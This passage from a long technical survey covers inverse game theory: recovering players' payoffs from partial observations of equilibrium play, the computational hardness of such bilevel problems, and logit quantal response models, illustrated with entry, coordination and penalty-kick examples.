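| 1.1 | Mixed, A 48% of the time | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
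| 3 | Both at A | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The optimistic fit is t = 3/7, which reproduces the data exactly. It implies that the friends prefer B although they go to A more often, because in a mixed equilibrium each friend's probabilities make the other indifferent. Minimising regret gives the same value. But an observer who uses this game to predict play and assumes payoff dominance will predict that both friends always go to B, which gives the largest loss in the table.

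Under payoff dominance, the friends both go to B when t is below 1 and both go to A when it is above 1. The loss is therefore a step function of t, equal to 0.49 below 1 and 0.09 above 1. Every t above 1 fits equally well and implies that the friends prefer A, which is the opposite of what the optimistic fit implies.

The step also causes trouble for most search methods, which measure how the loss changes when the unknowns change slightly and move in the direction that lowers it. Here the slope is zero everywhere except at t = 1, where it is undefined, so a search that starts at t = 0.5 stays there. With one unknown, the observer can try values on both sides of 1 instead, but ten unknowns with ten values each would give 10 billion combinations. Aswani and colleagues recommend this kind of enumeration only for problems with at most four or five parameters.

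The loss can also have steps when there is only one decision-maker. *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* (2016) gives an example in which an agent chooses y between −1 and 1 to minimize (x + u)·y, and the observer knows u but not x. The agent chooses −1 if x + u is positive and 1 if it is negative. As the observer tries different values of x, the predicted choice changes only where x + u crosses zero, so the loss is flat between those points.

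The pessimistic loss is 0.49 for every t, because both friends going to B is always an equilibrium, so the observer learns nothing about t from it. In other games the pessimistic version does distinguish between payoffs, but it favours those with a single equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 is always in the market and firm 2 is always out. The original entry payoffs fit exactly in the optimistic version but badly in the pessimistic one, because they also allow firm 2 to be in and firm 1 out. The payoffs in which firm 1 has low costs fit exactly in both versions, even if they are wrong. To evaluate the pessimistic loss, the observer must also know every equilibrium of each candidate game. Fu and colleagues note that, without listing them all, it is hard even to tell whether a fit is correct.

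The optimistic version can also be written as a search over t alone, which finds the closest equilibrium for each t, or as a joint search over t and the equilibrium. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) explain that the two may have different local solutions, meaning points that no small change improves. In the friends' game, a joint search that starts at t = 1 with both friends at A, where the loss is 0.09, stops there because the other equilibria of nearby games are far away and no small change reduces the loss. A search over t alone uses the mixed equilibrium at t = 1, where the loss is 0.04, and can reduce the loss further by lowering t.

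### Why unknown play and unknown payoffs don't combine well

Assuming correlated equilibrium makes the lower level easier, since for any given t the correlated equilibria satisfy linear inequalities. Let P(A, B) be the probability that friend 1 goes to A and friend 2 goes to B. Friend 1 obeys if

t·P(A, A) ≥ P(A, B) and P(B, B) ≥ t·P(B, A),

and friend 2's conditions are similar. As before, these inequalities are linear if the observer knows either t or the probabilities. If both are unknown, the set of solutions is no longer convex. The halfway point between two solutions may not be a solution:

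| | t | P(A, A) | P(B, B) | t·P(A, A) | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Second solution | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Halfway point | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | No |

P(A, B) is zero in all three rows, so the first condition requires t·P(A, A) to be at least zero. At the halfway point this product is −1/2. The condition fails because a friend told to go to A would lose 1 by meeting there and would rather go to B.

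Alternating between improving the play with the payoffs fixed and improving the payoffs with the play fixed can get stuck. Suppose the observer starts at t = −3, where the only correlated equilibrium has both friends at B, with a loss of 0.49. Varying t while that play stays fixed doesn't change the loss, so this step gives no reason to change t. Yet for any t of at least 0, there is a correlated equilibrium with a loss of zero, in which the friends use a shared signal to both go to A 70% of the time and both go to B the other 30%.

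### Turning two levels into one

Researchers often replace the lower-level problem with the conditions that define its solution. In a game, these complementarity conditions require each action to be either unused or a best response. A solver can treat each condition as a yes-or-no choice and search through the combinations. *NashOpt* (2025), a paper on a software library for computing equilibria, tests this on a game with ten players who each choose ten numbers. In less than a tenth of a second, the solver found values for five unknown parameters that reproduce a target equilibrium almost exactly. The target came from the same model without errors, so an exact fit existed.

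*Aerial GRIPPER* (2026), a paper on real-time planning, notes that this approach adds many variables and constraints. The alternative is to calculate how the equilibrium moves when the payoffs change, and use that to follow the slope of the loss downward. In the friends' mixed equilibrium at t = 1, a small increase in t lowers the probability of going to A by a quarter of that increase. The loss then rises at a rate of 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the method lowers t towards 3/7. But if the solver returns an equilibrium in which both friends go to the same place, a small change in t doesn't move it, and the slope is again zero.

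A third approach is to let the play be slightly out of equilibrium and to penalise regret:

minimise α·(misfit) + β·(total regret) over θ and s, with α and β positive.

Goktas and colleagues use this when the observer doesn't see the equilibrium itself. If some payoffs and equilibrium fit the data exactly, both terms can be zero, so the weights α and β don't affect which solutions are best. Otherwise the answer depends on the weights, and the fitted play may not be an equilibrium. The problem is no longer convex, because it now includes finding an equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues guarantee only that their method approaches a point where the slope is zero.

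They tested it on hourly electricity prices in Spain from 2015 to 2020. In their game, re-sellers set prices for electricity today and tomorrow, and consumers with limited budgets decide how much to buy. The data included prices and total demand but not each consumer's purchases. The game's forecasts had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a widely used statistical method that predicts a series from its own past.

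The comparison has weaknesses. Goktas and colleagues trained the final models on data up to December 2018 but tested them on data from January 2018 onwards, so the training data included a third of the test period. They also ran their method from five random starting points and reported only the best result. Even good forecasts would not show that the payoffs are right. The electricity game assumes that consumers swap goods at fixed rates, and in simulated markets with the same assumption, the method recovered both budgets and tastes only 12% of the time.

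## How hard is the bilevel problem, and where does the hardness come from?

Fitting payoffs to incomplete data can be hard for three separate reasons. The computer has to work out which actions the players use, it may have to find one particular equilibrium among many, and in large games it may have difficulty finding any equilibrium.

### Two linear levels are already hard

A computer can solve a linear program quickly, but Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that a bilevel problem made of two linear programs is NP-hard. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) lists later hardness results, including that it is NP-hard even to check whether a given point is a local solution. So when a search stops, we can't always confirm quickly that no small change would improve its answer.

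The difficulty comes from complementarity conditions. At the optimum of a linear program, each constraint either holds with equality or has no influence on the solution. If we knew which lower-level constraints hold with equality, we could merge the two levels into one linear program. Otherwise we may have to consider every combination of constraints that could hold with equality, and m constraints have up to 2ᵐ combinations. The feasible set for each combination is a convex polyhedron, but the union of these sets need not be convex.

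In a game, the yes-or-no question is whether a player uses a given action. A player with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, or sets of actions used with positive probability. In a two-player game without payoff ties, the two players' supports must be the same size in any equilibrium, but if each player has n actions, the number of such pairs still grows exponentially with n.

| Actions per player | Pairs of supports | Pairs of equal size | Time to check these at a million per second |
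|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | Instant |
| 10 | 1,046,529 | 184,755 | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 38 hours |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ years |

Fixing the supports of both players' strategies makes the problem linear if the observer knows the payoffs. It may not if the payoffs are also unknown, because the equilibrium conditions can still multiply unknown payoffs by unknown probabilities.

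A bilevel linear program becomes easy if the number of lower-level variables or constraints is fixed, because the number of combinations then stays manageable. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that fixing the number of upper-level variables does not have the same effect. The problem is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard but with solutions that are quick to check, even with one upper-level variable θ between 0 and 1, such as a single unknown payoff.

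Their proof stores many true-or-false values in that one number by writing θ in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 1. For example, 0.101 stands for true, false, true and equals 1/3 + 1/27 = 10/27. A linear program can recover the digits one at a time. The digits after the first add at most 1/6 to θ, so θ is at least 1/3 if the first digit is 1 and at most 1/6 if it is 0. The first digit is therefore 6θ − 1, with anything below 0 replaced by 0 and anything above 1 replaced by 1. Subtracting a third of that digit from θ and multiplying the result by 3 moves the next digit into first place, where the same calculation recovers it.

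As θ moves from 0 to 1, its digits run through every combination of true and false. Sugishita and Carvalho set up the problem so that its best value is −1 if some combination satisfies a given logical formula and 0 if none does. A grid search over θ would not work because, with 30 digits, values that stand for different combinations can be only 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart.

This theorem covers lower levels that are linear programs, such as one person's choice. In a game, multiple equilibria add another difficulty.

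### Choosing among equilibria

Even if the observer knows all the payoffs, so that nothing is left to decide at the upper level, it can be hard to tell whether any equilibrium matches partial data. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved several results of this kind in 1989. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) reprove most of them and add new ones by turning a logical formula into a two-player game.

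Suppose the formula has n variables and a list of clauses, such as "x or y". Each player can choose a literal ("x is true" or "x is false"), a variable, a clause, or to opt out. Both players have the same payoffs:

| Own action | Other player's action | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Any literal except the opposite one | 1 |
| Literal | The opposite literal, or anything that isn't a literal | −2 |
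| Variable | A literal about that variable | 2 − n |
| Variable | A literal about another variable | 2 |
| Clause | A literal that satisfies it | 2 − n |
| Clause | A literal that doesn't satisfy it | 2 |
| Variable or clause | Anything that isn't a literal | −2 |
| Opt out | Opt out | 0 |
| Opt out | Anything else | 1 |

Both players opting out is an equilibrium. In every other equilibrium, the players use the same n literals, one for each variable, each with probability 1/n, and these literals satisfy every clause. Each player then earns 1.

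The variable and clause actions enforce this, although nobody plays them in equilibrium. If a player chose literals about x less than 1/n of the time, the other could get a payoff above 1 by choosing the variable x. If the literals left a clause unsatisfied, the other could get a payoff of 2 by choosing that clause.

For example, the formula "(x or y) and (y or not x)" is true exactly when y is true. Two assignments satisfy it, so the game has three equilibria, one for each assignment and one in which both players opt out. If both players mixed "x is true" and "y is false", either could earn 2 by choosing the clause "y or not x".

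Suppose the observer sees only that player 1 never opts out. Some equilibrium matches this observation if and only if the formula can be true, so matching partial data is NP-hard even when the payoffs are known. If the misfit is the probability that player 1 opts out, the optimistic loss is 0 when the formula can be true and 1 when it can't, so even a rough estimate of the loss would be enough to decide whether the formula can be true. The pessimistic version is hard for a similar reason. If the observer sees both players opt out, all equilibria match the data only if the formula can't be true.

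Counting equilibria is also hard. This game has one more equilibrium than there are ways to satisfy the formula, so Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that counting equilibria is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This affects a researcher who assumes that every equilibrium is equally likely, because predicting play then means averaging over all of them.

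These difficulties disappear if the observer sees both players' full strategies, which are quick to check.

### Computing any equilibrium

Finding a single Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard, so the problem is hard even for an observer who would accept any equilibrium. Allowing small errors doesn't necessarily make it easier. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) notes that in two-player games, the problem stays PPAD-complete if the permitted regret shrinks as a fixed inverse power of the game's size.

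In some games with many players, equilibria are hard to find even if a constant error is allowed. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete for some constant error, even when each player has two actions and three neighbours. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) finds the exact error at which the problem changes from hard to easy in two-action polymatrix games, if every action a player uses must be nearly best.

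Correlated equilibria are easy to find when a table lists the payoffs. In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden extended this result to games with many players, provided that each player has few actions and a computer can quickly calculate expected payoffs when players act independently. Anagnostides and colleagues examine games where players have many actions, for example when an action consists of d numbers between 0 and 1.

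Their proof uses fixed sets. A fixed point of a function f is a point that f leaves unchanged. A fixed set is a finite set of points in which each point is an average of the values that f takes on the set. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x for numbers from 0 to 1, the only fixed point is 1/2, but 0.2 and 0.8 together form a fixed set because f swaps them.

A simple game links fixed sets to correlated equilibria. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y. Player 1 loses the squared distance between x and y, and player 2 loses the squared distance between y and f(x).

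1. If the mediator suggests x to player 1, the best response is the average of the y's that may accompany it.
2. If the mediator suggests y to player 2, the best response is the average of f(x) over the x's that may accompany it.
3. In a correlated equilibrium, each x that the mediator suggests is therefore an average of values of f at suggested x's, so these x's form a fixed set.

In a Nash equilibrium, x = y and y = f(x), so x is a fixed point.

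Fixed sets are no easier to find than fixed points, although the swap of 0.2 and 0.8 suggests otherwise. To prove this, Anagnostides and colleagues slow the function down, so that each point x moves only a small fraction of the way to f(x). This keeps the fixed points but removes many of the other fixed sets. At a tenth of full speed, 0.2 moves to 0.26 and 0.8 to 0.74, so the two points no longer form a fixed set. More generally, if a cycle has few points and each step is tiny, its points must lie close together, and f must leave them almost unchanged. Other fixed sets can survive at a single speed, so the proof runs the function at several speeds at once.

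Finding a correlated equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard in some two-player concave games, where each player's payoff is a concave function of their own choice. The theorem applies when the answer must be a list of outcomes whose length is at most a fixed power of d, and the permitted regret is small compared with that length. If the list can be longer, on the order of 1/ε points for an error of ε, applying f repeatedly finds a fixed set. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove hardness for polytope games, in which linear inequalities describe each player's possible choices.

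### Does the hardness carry over to fitting payoffs?

In all these equilibrium results, the payoffs are known. Making them unknown can make the problem easier, because an observer who allows every payoff can always set them all to zero, which fits any data. The problem becomes hard when the observer restricts the payoffs. In the extreme case, the restrictions leave only one possible game, and the observer faces Conitzer and Sandholm's problem.

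In *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, Buchheim and Duer (2026) study the inverse problem for linear programs rather than games. They ask whether an observer can choose a program's parameters so that a given target becomes an optimal solution. The parameters can affect both the objective and the constraint limits.

- If the program consists of equations and the requirement that no variable is negative, the target reveals which variables are zero. The remaining conditions are linear, so the problem is easy.
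- If the program has general inequalities with adjustable limits, the target doesn't reveal which inequalities will hold with equality. The problem is then NP-hard.
- If the target fixes only some of the variables, the problem is NP-complete even for programs of the easy kind, and even if it fixes just one.

The problem is easier when the equilibrium is fully observed, because the observation shows which actions the players use. Partial data do not show this. Buchheim and Duer also find cases that stay manageable when only a few variables of the target are missing.

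The next table separates inverse problems, in which the payoffs or other parameters are unknown, from problems that are only part of an inverse problem.

| Problem | Payoffs or parameters | Play or solution | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit payoffs to an equilibrium | Unknown | Known | Easy |
| Fit payoffs and find who affects whom | Unknown | Known | NP-hard |
| Fit a linear program to part of its solution | Unknown | Partly known | NP-complete |
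| Find an equilibrium that matches partial data | Known | Partly known | NP-hard |
| Count the Nash equilibria | Known | Unknown | #P-hard |
| Find any Nash equilibrium | Known | Unknown | PPAD-hard |
| Find any correlated equilibrium | Known | Unknown | Easy from a payoff table, PPAD-hard in some concave and polytope games |

### Approximate equilibria after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness and PPAD-hardness compare the difficulty of problems but don't give running times. To get lower bounds on running time, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above 0, every method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

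In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved ETH with an algorithm found by an AI model, and each had the result checked in the proof assistant Lean. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that its model found the core algorithm without human input. The exponent in OpenAI's running time grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which is a shrinking fraction of n. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler disproof appeared within about a month.

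None of the hardness results in the table above depends on ETH, so the disproof doesn't affect them. It doesn't help anyone fit payoffs in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Even in theory, the algorithm helps only with problems that translate compactly into 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that planning the shortest tour through a set of cities isn't one of them, because the translation adds too many variables.

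The disproof of ETH does affect results on approximate equilibria. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed how to find an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions each in about N^(log N) steps, by trying all strategies that mix evenly over short lists of actions. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved in 2015 that, if ETH holds, no method is much faster at finding an approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Because ETH is false, their proof no longer rules out a much faster method.

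A slightly weaker bound holds under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to this hypothesis, which they show is equivalent to assuming that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it. Brunner and colleagues also prove that most bounds based on ETH, including bounds for approximation, remain true under the hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. Braverman and colleagues turn a formula of size s into a game with roughly 2^√s actions. By the rule that Brunner and colleagues give, finding the best approximate equilibrium under the hypothesis therefore takes more than N^((log N)^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0.

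For an observer who would accept any approximate equilibrium, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves nearly the same bound for some constant error. The proof uses a different assumption, ETH for PPAD, which is about a problem called End-of-Line. In this problem, two small circuits describe a huge network of paths, and the task is to find the end of a path, much as the Lemke–Howson algorithm does. ETH for PPAD assumes that this takes about 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the circuits' description.

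The new 3-SAT algorithms can search for such an end, because a formula about as long as the circuits can encode the condition that a point is an end. They therefore rule out the strictest version of the assumption, in which the exponent is proportional to n. But the version that Rubinstein uses, which *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) restates, allows the exponent to be smaller than n by logarithmic factors. The algorithms reduce the exponent by less than one such factor, so they do not affect Rubinstein's result.

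### When a few players are out of equilibrium

The problem may stay hard even if an observer allows a few players to be far from their best response. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) conjectures that in games with many players, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies with which all but a small fraction of players have almost nothing to gain by deviating. The conjecture is called PCP for PPAD, after probabilistically checkable proofs, which play a similar role for NP-hard problems.

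*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an OpenAI model produced by early October, includes a proof of PCP for PPAD. It proves the original, stronger version, in which translating a PPAD problem into such a game makes it only slightly larger, so estimates of running time carry over almost unchanged. Together with ETH for PPAD, this gives another way to derive the bound for two-player games that Rubinstein had already proved. It also strengthens the hardness result for correlated equilibria in polytope games. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that result for extremely small errors, and showed that PCP for PPAD would extend it to errors that shrink only as a fixed power of the game's size.

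The theorem gives little indication of how many players can be out of equilibrium before the problem becomes easy. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a fast method that leaves at most about a quarter of the players out of equilibrium in polymatrix games where each player has a few actions and at most two others affect their payoff. In these games, the problem can therefore be hard only if the permitted fraction is smaller than that. Nobody has yet proved hardness for a specific fraction, such as 1%.

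### Are hard cases rare?

These hardness results are for the worst case, and real industries are unlikely to have payoffs that encode a logical formula. Random games give some support to the idea that typical cases are easier, since most large random games have a pure equilibrium, which a computer can find by checking each outcome in the payoff table.

But this only helps find some equilibrium, and an observer needs the one that matches the data. Large random games have so many equilibria on average that listing them all to compare with partial data is impractical. It is still unclear whether typical cases of this matching problem are hard, because a search might find the right equilibrium without listing the others.

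Exact methods avoid listing by ruling out many combinations at once. Suppose the observer knows the payoffs. For each action a, let z(a) be 1 if the player may use it and 0 if not. Let s(a) be its probability and loss(a) the amount by which it falls short of the player's best action. The complementarity condition then becomes

s(a) ≤ z(a) and loss(a) ≤ M·(1 − z(a)),

where M is a number that no loss can exceed. If z(a) is 1, the loss must be zero, and if z(a) is 0, the action has probability zero. Everything is linear except the requirement that each z(a) is 0 or 1, so this is a mixed-integer linear program if the misfit is linear too.

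In the entry game, M can be 2. Suppose the observer sees only that firm 1 enters two-thirds of the time. Then z = 1 for both of firm 1's actions, so entering and staying out must give it the same payoff. This means 2 − 3q = 0, so firm 2 enters with probability q = 2/3. Only one of the nine pairs of supports fits this observation.

When the data leave more possibilities open, a solver can use branch and bound. It fixes some of the z's and lets the rest take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. No way of setting the remaining z's to 0 or 1 can give a smaller misfit than the minimum of that program, so if the minimum is worse than the best fit so far, the solver can skip all of them. When it finishes, it has proved that no better fit exists, but in the worst case it has to examine exponentially many combinations.

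When payoffs are unknown, the program also has to multiply them by probabilities. M depends on the payoffs too, so the observer must set limits on them in advance. If M is too small, the program can exclude the true answer. Sugishita and Carvalho found a published theorem that fails partly for this reason, because its proof kept the values of M from one problem after changing that problem into another.

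How large a game exact methods can handle depends on the kind of game. Ciliberto and Tamer could list every pure equilibrium because their airline game has only 64 outcomes. The *NashOpt* software handled ten players who each choose ten numbers, though only with error-free data.

Economists often give up the guarantee of an exact method and use constrained estimation, which Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed in 2012. A solver searches for the payoffs and the players' strategies together, with the equilibrium conditions as constraints, instead of solving for an equilibrium at every guess of the payoffs. The strategies need to form an equilibrium only when the solver finishes, which can save much of the work. But this joint search can stop at a local solution, as in the friends' game. Starting it from many points makes a good fit more likely but doesn't prove that the fit is the best one.

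## Does a model of imperfect choice make payoffs recoverable?

In a Nash equilibrium, players never use an action whose expected payoff is even slightly lower than another's. Real people make mistakes, and they usually make mistakes with small payoff losses more often than mistakes with large ones. An observer who has a formula linking how often people make a mistake to how much payoff they lose can treat mistakes as evidence about payoffs.

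### The logit formula

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed the quantal response equilibrium, the model of partly random choice used in the earlier stag hunt. Players correctly anticipate how often the others choose each action. Most applications use the logit version, in which player i chooses action a with probability

sᵢ(a) = e^(λ·uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b e^(λ·uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)).

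The precision λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. At λ = 0 a player chooses every action equally often, and as λ grows the player comes closer to a best response. We can derive the formula by assuming that players misjudge each action's payoff by a random error and pick the action that looks best. The errors must be independent and come from the extreme value distribution, a skewed bell curve.

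Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

log(sᵢ(a)/sᵢ(b)) = λ · [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)].

If the observer knows λ and the probabilities, this equation is linear in the payoffs. Every action has positive probability, so every action gives an equation. All-zero payoffs no longer fit every pattern of play, because they predict that players choose all their actions equally often. Terms that depend only on the other players' actions still cancel.

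### How many equilibria remain

The logit formula also describes a player who maximises expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of their own strategy. The entropy term makes the equilibrium unique in two-player zero-sum games, because these games then pass the test for strict monotonicity, which requires a negative sum. The payoff terms in that sum add up to zero, and the entropy terms make it negative.

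*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium in games with more players. The paper writes the cost of each action as a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of all the players' probabilities, and collects the weights in a matrix C. The equilibrium is unique if x·Cx ≥ 0 for every vector x and each player's own block of C is symmetric. This is restrictive, because in an ordinary two-player payoff table, where a player's own probabilities don't change what each action costs, it holds only if the two players' costs, apart from the fixed amounts, sum to zero in every outcome. When the condition does hold, the equilibrium changes smoothly with the costs, so a bilevel search can use gradients. Yu and colleagues use this to find costs that lead players to a desired outcome, though their search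 guarantees only a local solution.

The entry game doesn't meet the condition. With its true payoffs, it has one logit equilibrium if λ is below about 1.37 and three if λ is higher.

| Precision λ | Entry rates of firms 1 and 2 in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% and 57% |
| 2 | 60% and 60%; 96% and 15%; 15% and 96% |
| 5 | 63% and 63%; over 99.9% and 0.7%; 0.7% and over 99.9% |

McKelvey and Palfrey show that the logit model can also be used to select an equilibrium. In almost all games, its equilibria form a path that starts from equal probabilities at λ = 0 and leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows. Suppose firm 1 has slightly lower costs, so that entering pays it 0.2 more whatever firm 2 does. Firm 1 then enters more often than firm 2 for every λ above 0 on the path, because at equal entry rates firm 1 would gain more from entering, and the firm that gains more enters more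 often. The path therefore leads to the equilibrium in which firm 1 has the market to itself, since that is the only Nash equilibrium in which firm 1 enters more often. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which Nash equilibrium the path reaches in two-by-two coordination games.

Real firms need not be on this path. If firm 2 had established itself first, the firms could stay in a quantal response equilibrium in which firm 2 almost always enters. An observer who assumed they were on the path would pick the wrong equilibrium.

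### The entry game is still underdetermined

Suppose the observer sees both firms enter two-thirds of the time. The odds of entering are then 2 to 1, so each firm's payoffs must satisfy log 2 = λ·(d_O/3 + 2d_E/3), or

d_O + 2d_E = 2.079/λ.

The right side was zero under Nash equilibrium. The new equation still has two unknown payoffs, and λ may be unknown too. If λ is 5, the right side is 0.416, and the payoff pairs (2, −0.79) and (−2, 1.21) both fit. The first pair describes shops that want to avoid each other, and the second describes shops that want to open together.

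Knowing d_O isn't enough either if the observer has to guess the precision. With d_O = 2, the same entry rate gives these answers:

| Assumed precision | Estimated d_E |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.48 |
| 5 | −0.79 |
| 20 | −0.95 |
| Unlimited (Nash) | −1.00 |

An observer who assumes a precision of 1 would conclude that two competing firms roughly break even, while one who assumes Nash equilibrium would conclude that each loses 1.

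If λ can be any positive number, the data show only that d_O + 2d_E is positive. Half of all payoff directions satisfy this condition, whereas only two are consistent with Nash equilibrium, so this observation is less informative under the more flexible model of behaviour.

If the firms have the same payoffs but enter at different rates, their two equations differ and together determine d_O and d_E, provided λ is known. The earlier stag hunt worked this way. Known subsidies would also help, but the observer would need to see play at three subsidy levels, one of which can be zero, because the precision λ is a third unknown.

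### Describing payoffs with fewer numbers

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices give equations about the same payoff table. But if each player has ten actions, the table has 100 entries, and one equilibrium gives only 18 equations. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, with a few unknown weights.

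Penalty kicks are a small example. Suppose the kicker gains α if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and β for shooting left, the kicker's stronger side, and the goalkeeper loses the same amounts. If the kicker shoots left with probability p and the goalkeeper dives left with probability q, the two equations are

log(q/(1 − q)) = λ·α·(2p − 1),

log(p/(1 − p)) = λ·[α·(1 − 2q) + β].

Suppose λ is 2, and the observer sees p = 0.625 and q = 0.622. The goalkeeper's equation gives α = 1, and the kicker's then gives β = 0.5. If the kicker had no stronger side, both players would choose each side half the time. The kicker's equation would then give β = 0, but the goalkeeper's would become 0 = 0, so α could take any value.

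Liao and colleagues prove the general rule. Each equation gives a row of coefficients for the unknown weights, and the weights are identified exactly when the rank of these rows, the number that are independent of one another, equals the number of weights. Their method has two steps:

1. Estimate each player's probabilities from how often they chose each action.
2. Find the weights that come closest to satisfying the equations, by least squares.

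The squared error summed over the payoff table shrinks at least as fast as n²/N, where N is the number of observations and n is the number of actions per player. If the rank is too low, the method returns a set of weights, which approaches the true feasible set at the same rate.

Tests of this on simulated games used 100 repetitions for each sample size from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In a game with two weights that met the rank condition, the estimates approached the true values at about the predicted rate. In a game with six weights that didn't meet it, the estimated payoffs were not guaranteed to approach the true ones, but the play predicted from them did approach the true play.

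The same gap between payoffs and play appears in the simulated six-period game. With ten times as much data, the error in predicted play fell by about two-thirds, but the error in the estimated rewards fell by only about 40%.

### Confusing the stakes with the precision

Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ. An observer who doesn't know λ can learn only the products of λ and the payoffs, because multiplying all the payoffs by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves observed play unchanged. In the penalty example, this observer learns that λα = 2 and λβ = 1, which fits either a precise kicker playing for small stakes or a careless one playing for large stakes.

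Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the payoffs and the precision together. They fix the overall size of the payoffs by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to a known number, usually 1. In the penalty example, a sum of 1 would give α = 0.89, β = 0.45 and λ = 2.24. They prove that the answer is unique if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. The errors in both the payoffs and the precision shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

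In a simulation, they compared this with methods that assume a value for the temperature, which is 1/λ. Each player had ten actions, the payoffs had five weights, and the observer had 10,000 observations.

| Temperature used (true value 2) | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| 1, assumed | 0.50 |
| 2, assumed | 0.14 |
| 4, assumed | 1.04 |
| Estimated | 0.12 |

The errors for wrong temperatures are about what we should expect. The true weights have length 1, so assuming half the true temperature halves the estimated weights, an error of 0.5, and assuming double gives an error of 1. The joint method does well without the temperature only because it is given the length of the weights, and a real observer rarely knows either. When Virk and colleagues gave it a length that was wrong by a factor of up to ten, it still recovered the relative sizes of the weights, but the estimated temperature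 was wrong by the same factor.

Relative sizes are enough for some predictions. An observer who knows that λα = 2 and λβ = 1 can work out how both players would behave if the kicker lost the advantage of the stronger side. But the observer can't predict the effect of a cash bonus for scoring, because that depends on how the bonus compares with the original stakes.

### When one player moves first

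In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader who tries different strategies to learn the follower's payoffs. The follower chooses by the logit formula, with a precision that the leader knows.

Suppose firm 1 leads in the entry game, and firm 2's precision is 1. If firm 1 commits to staying out, firm 2 enters 88% of the time, so its log odds of entering are 2, which is d_O. If firm 1 commits to entering, firm 2 enters 27% of the time, so its log odds are −1, which is d_E. A perfectly rational firm 2 would always enter in the first case and never in the second, so firm 1 would learn only the signs of d_O and d_E.

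In general, a leader with m actions needs m strategies, none of which is a weighted combination of the others, regardless of how many actions the follower has. The leader then learns the follower's payoffs, except for terms that depend only on the leader's action.

These terms don't affect the follower's choices, but the follower's mistakes can matter a great deal to the leader. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the follower earns 0.9 from one action and 1 from another, whatever the leader does. The leader has two actions to choose from:

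| Leader's action | Leader's payoff if the follower chooses the 0.9 action | Leader's payoff if the follower chooses the 1 action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.9 |
| Second | −99 | 1.1 |

Against a perfectly rational follower, the second action is slightly better for the leader. But a follower with a precision of 7.6, a value estimated from experiments with people, makes the mistake about 32% of the time, so the leader expects about 32 from the first action and −31 from the second.

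In practice, the leader sees only individual choices and has to estimate the follower's probabilities. Mistakes are informative only if the follower makes them often enough, but not so often that payoffs hardly matter. Suppose firm 1 commits to each of its two actions for 1,000 months:

| Firm 2's precision | Typical error in d_O | Typical error in d_E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
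| 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
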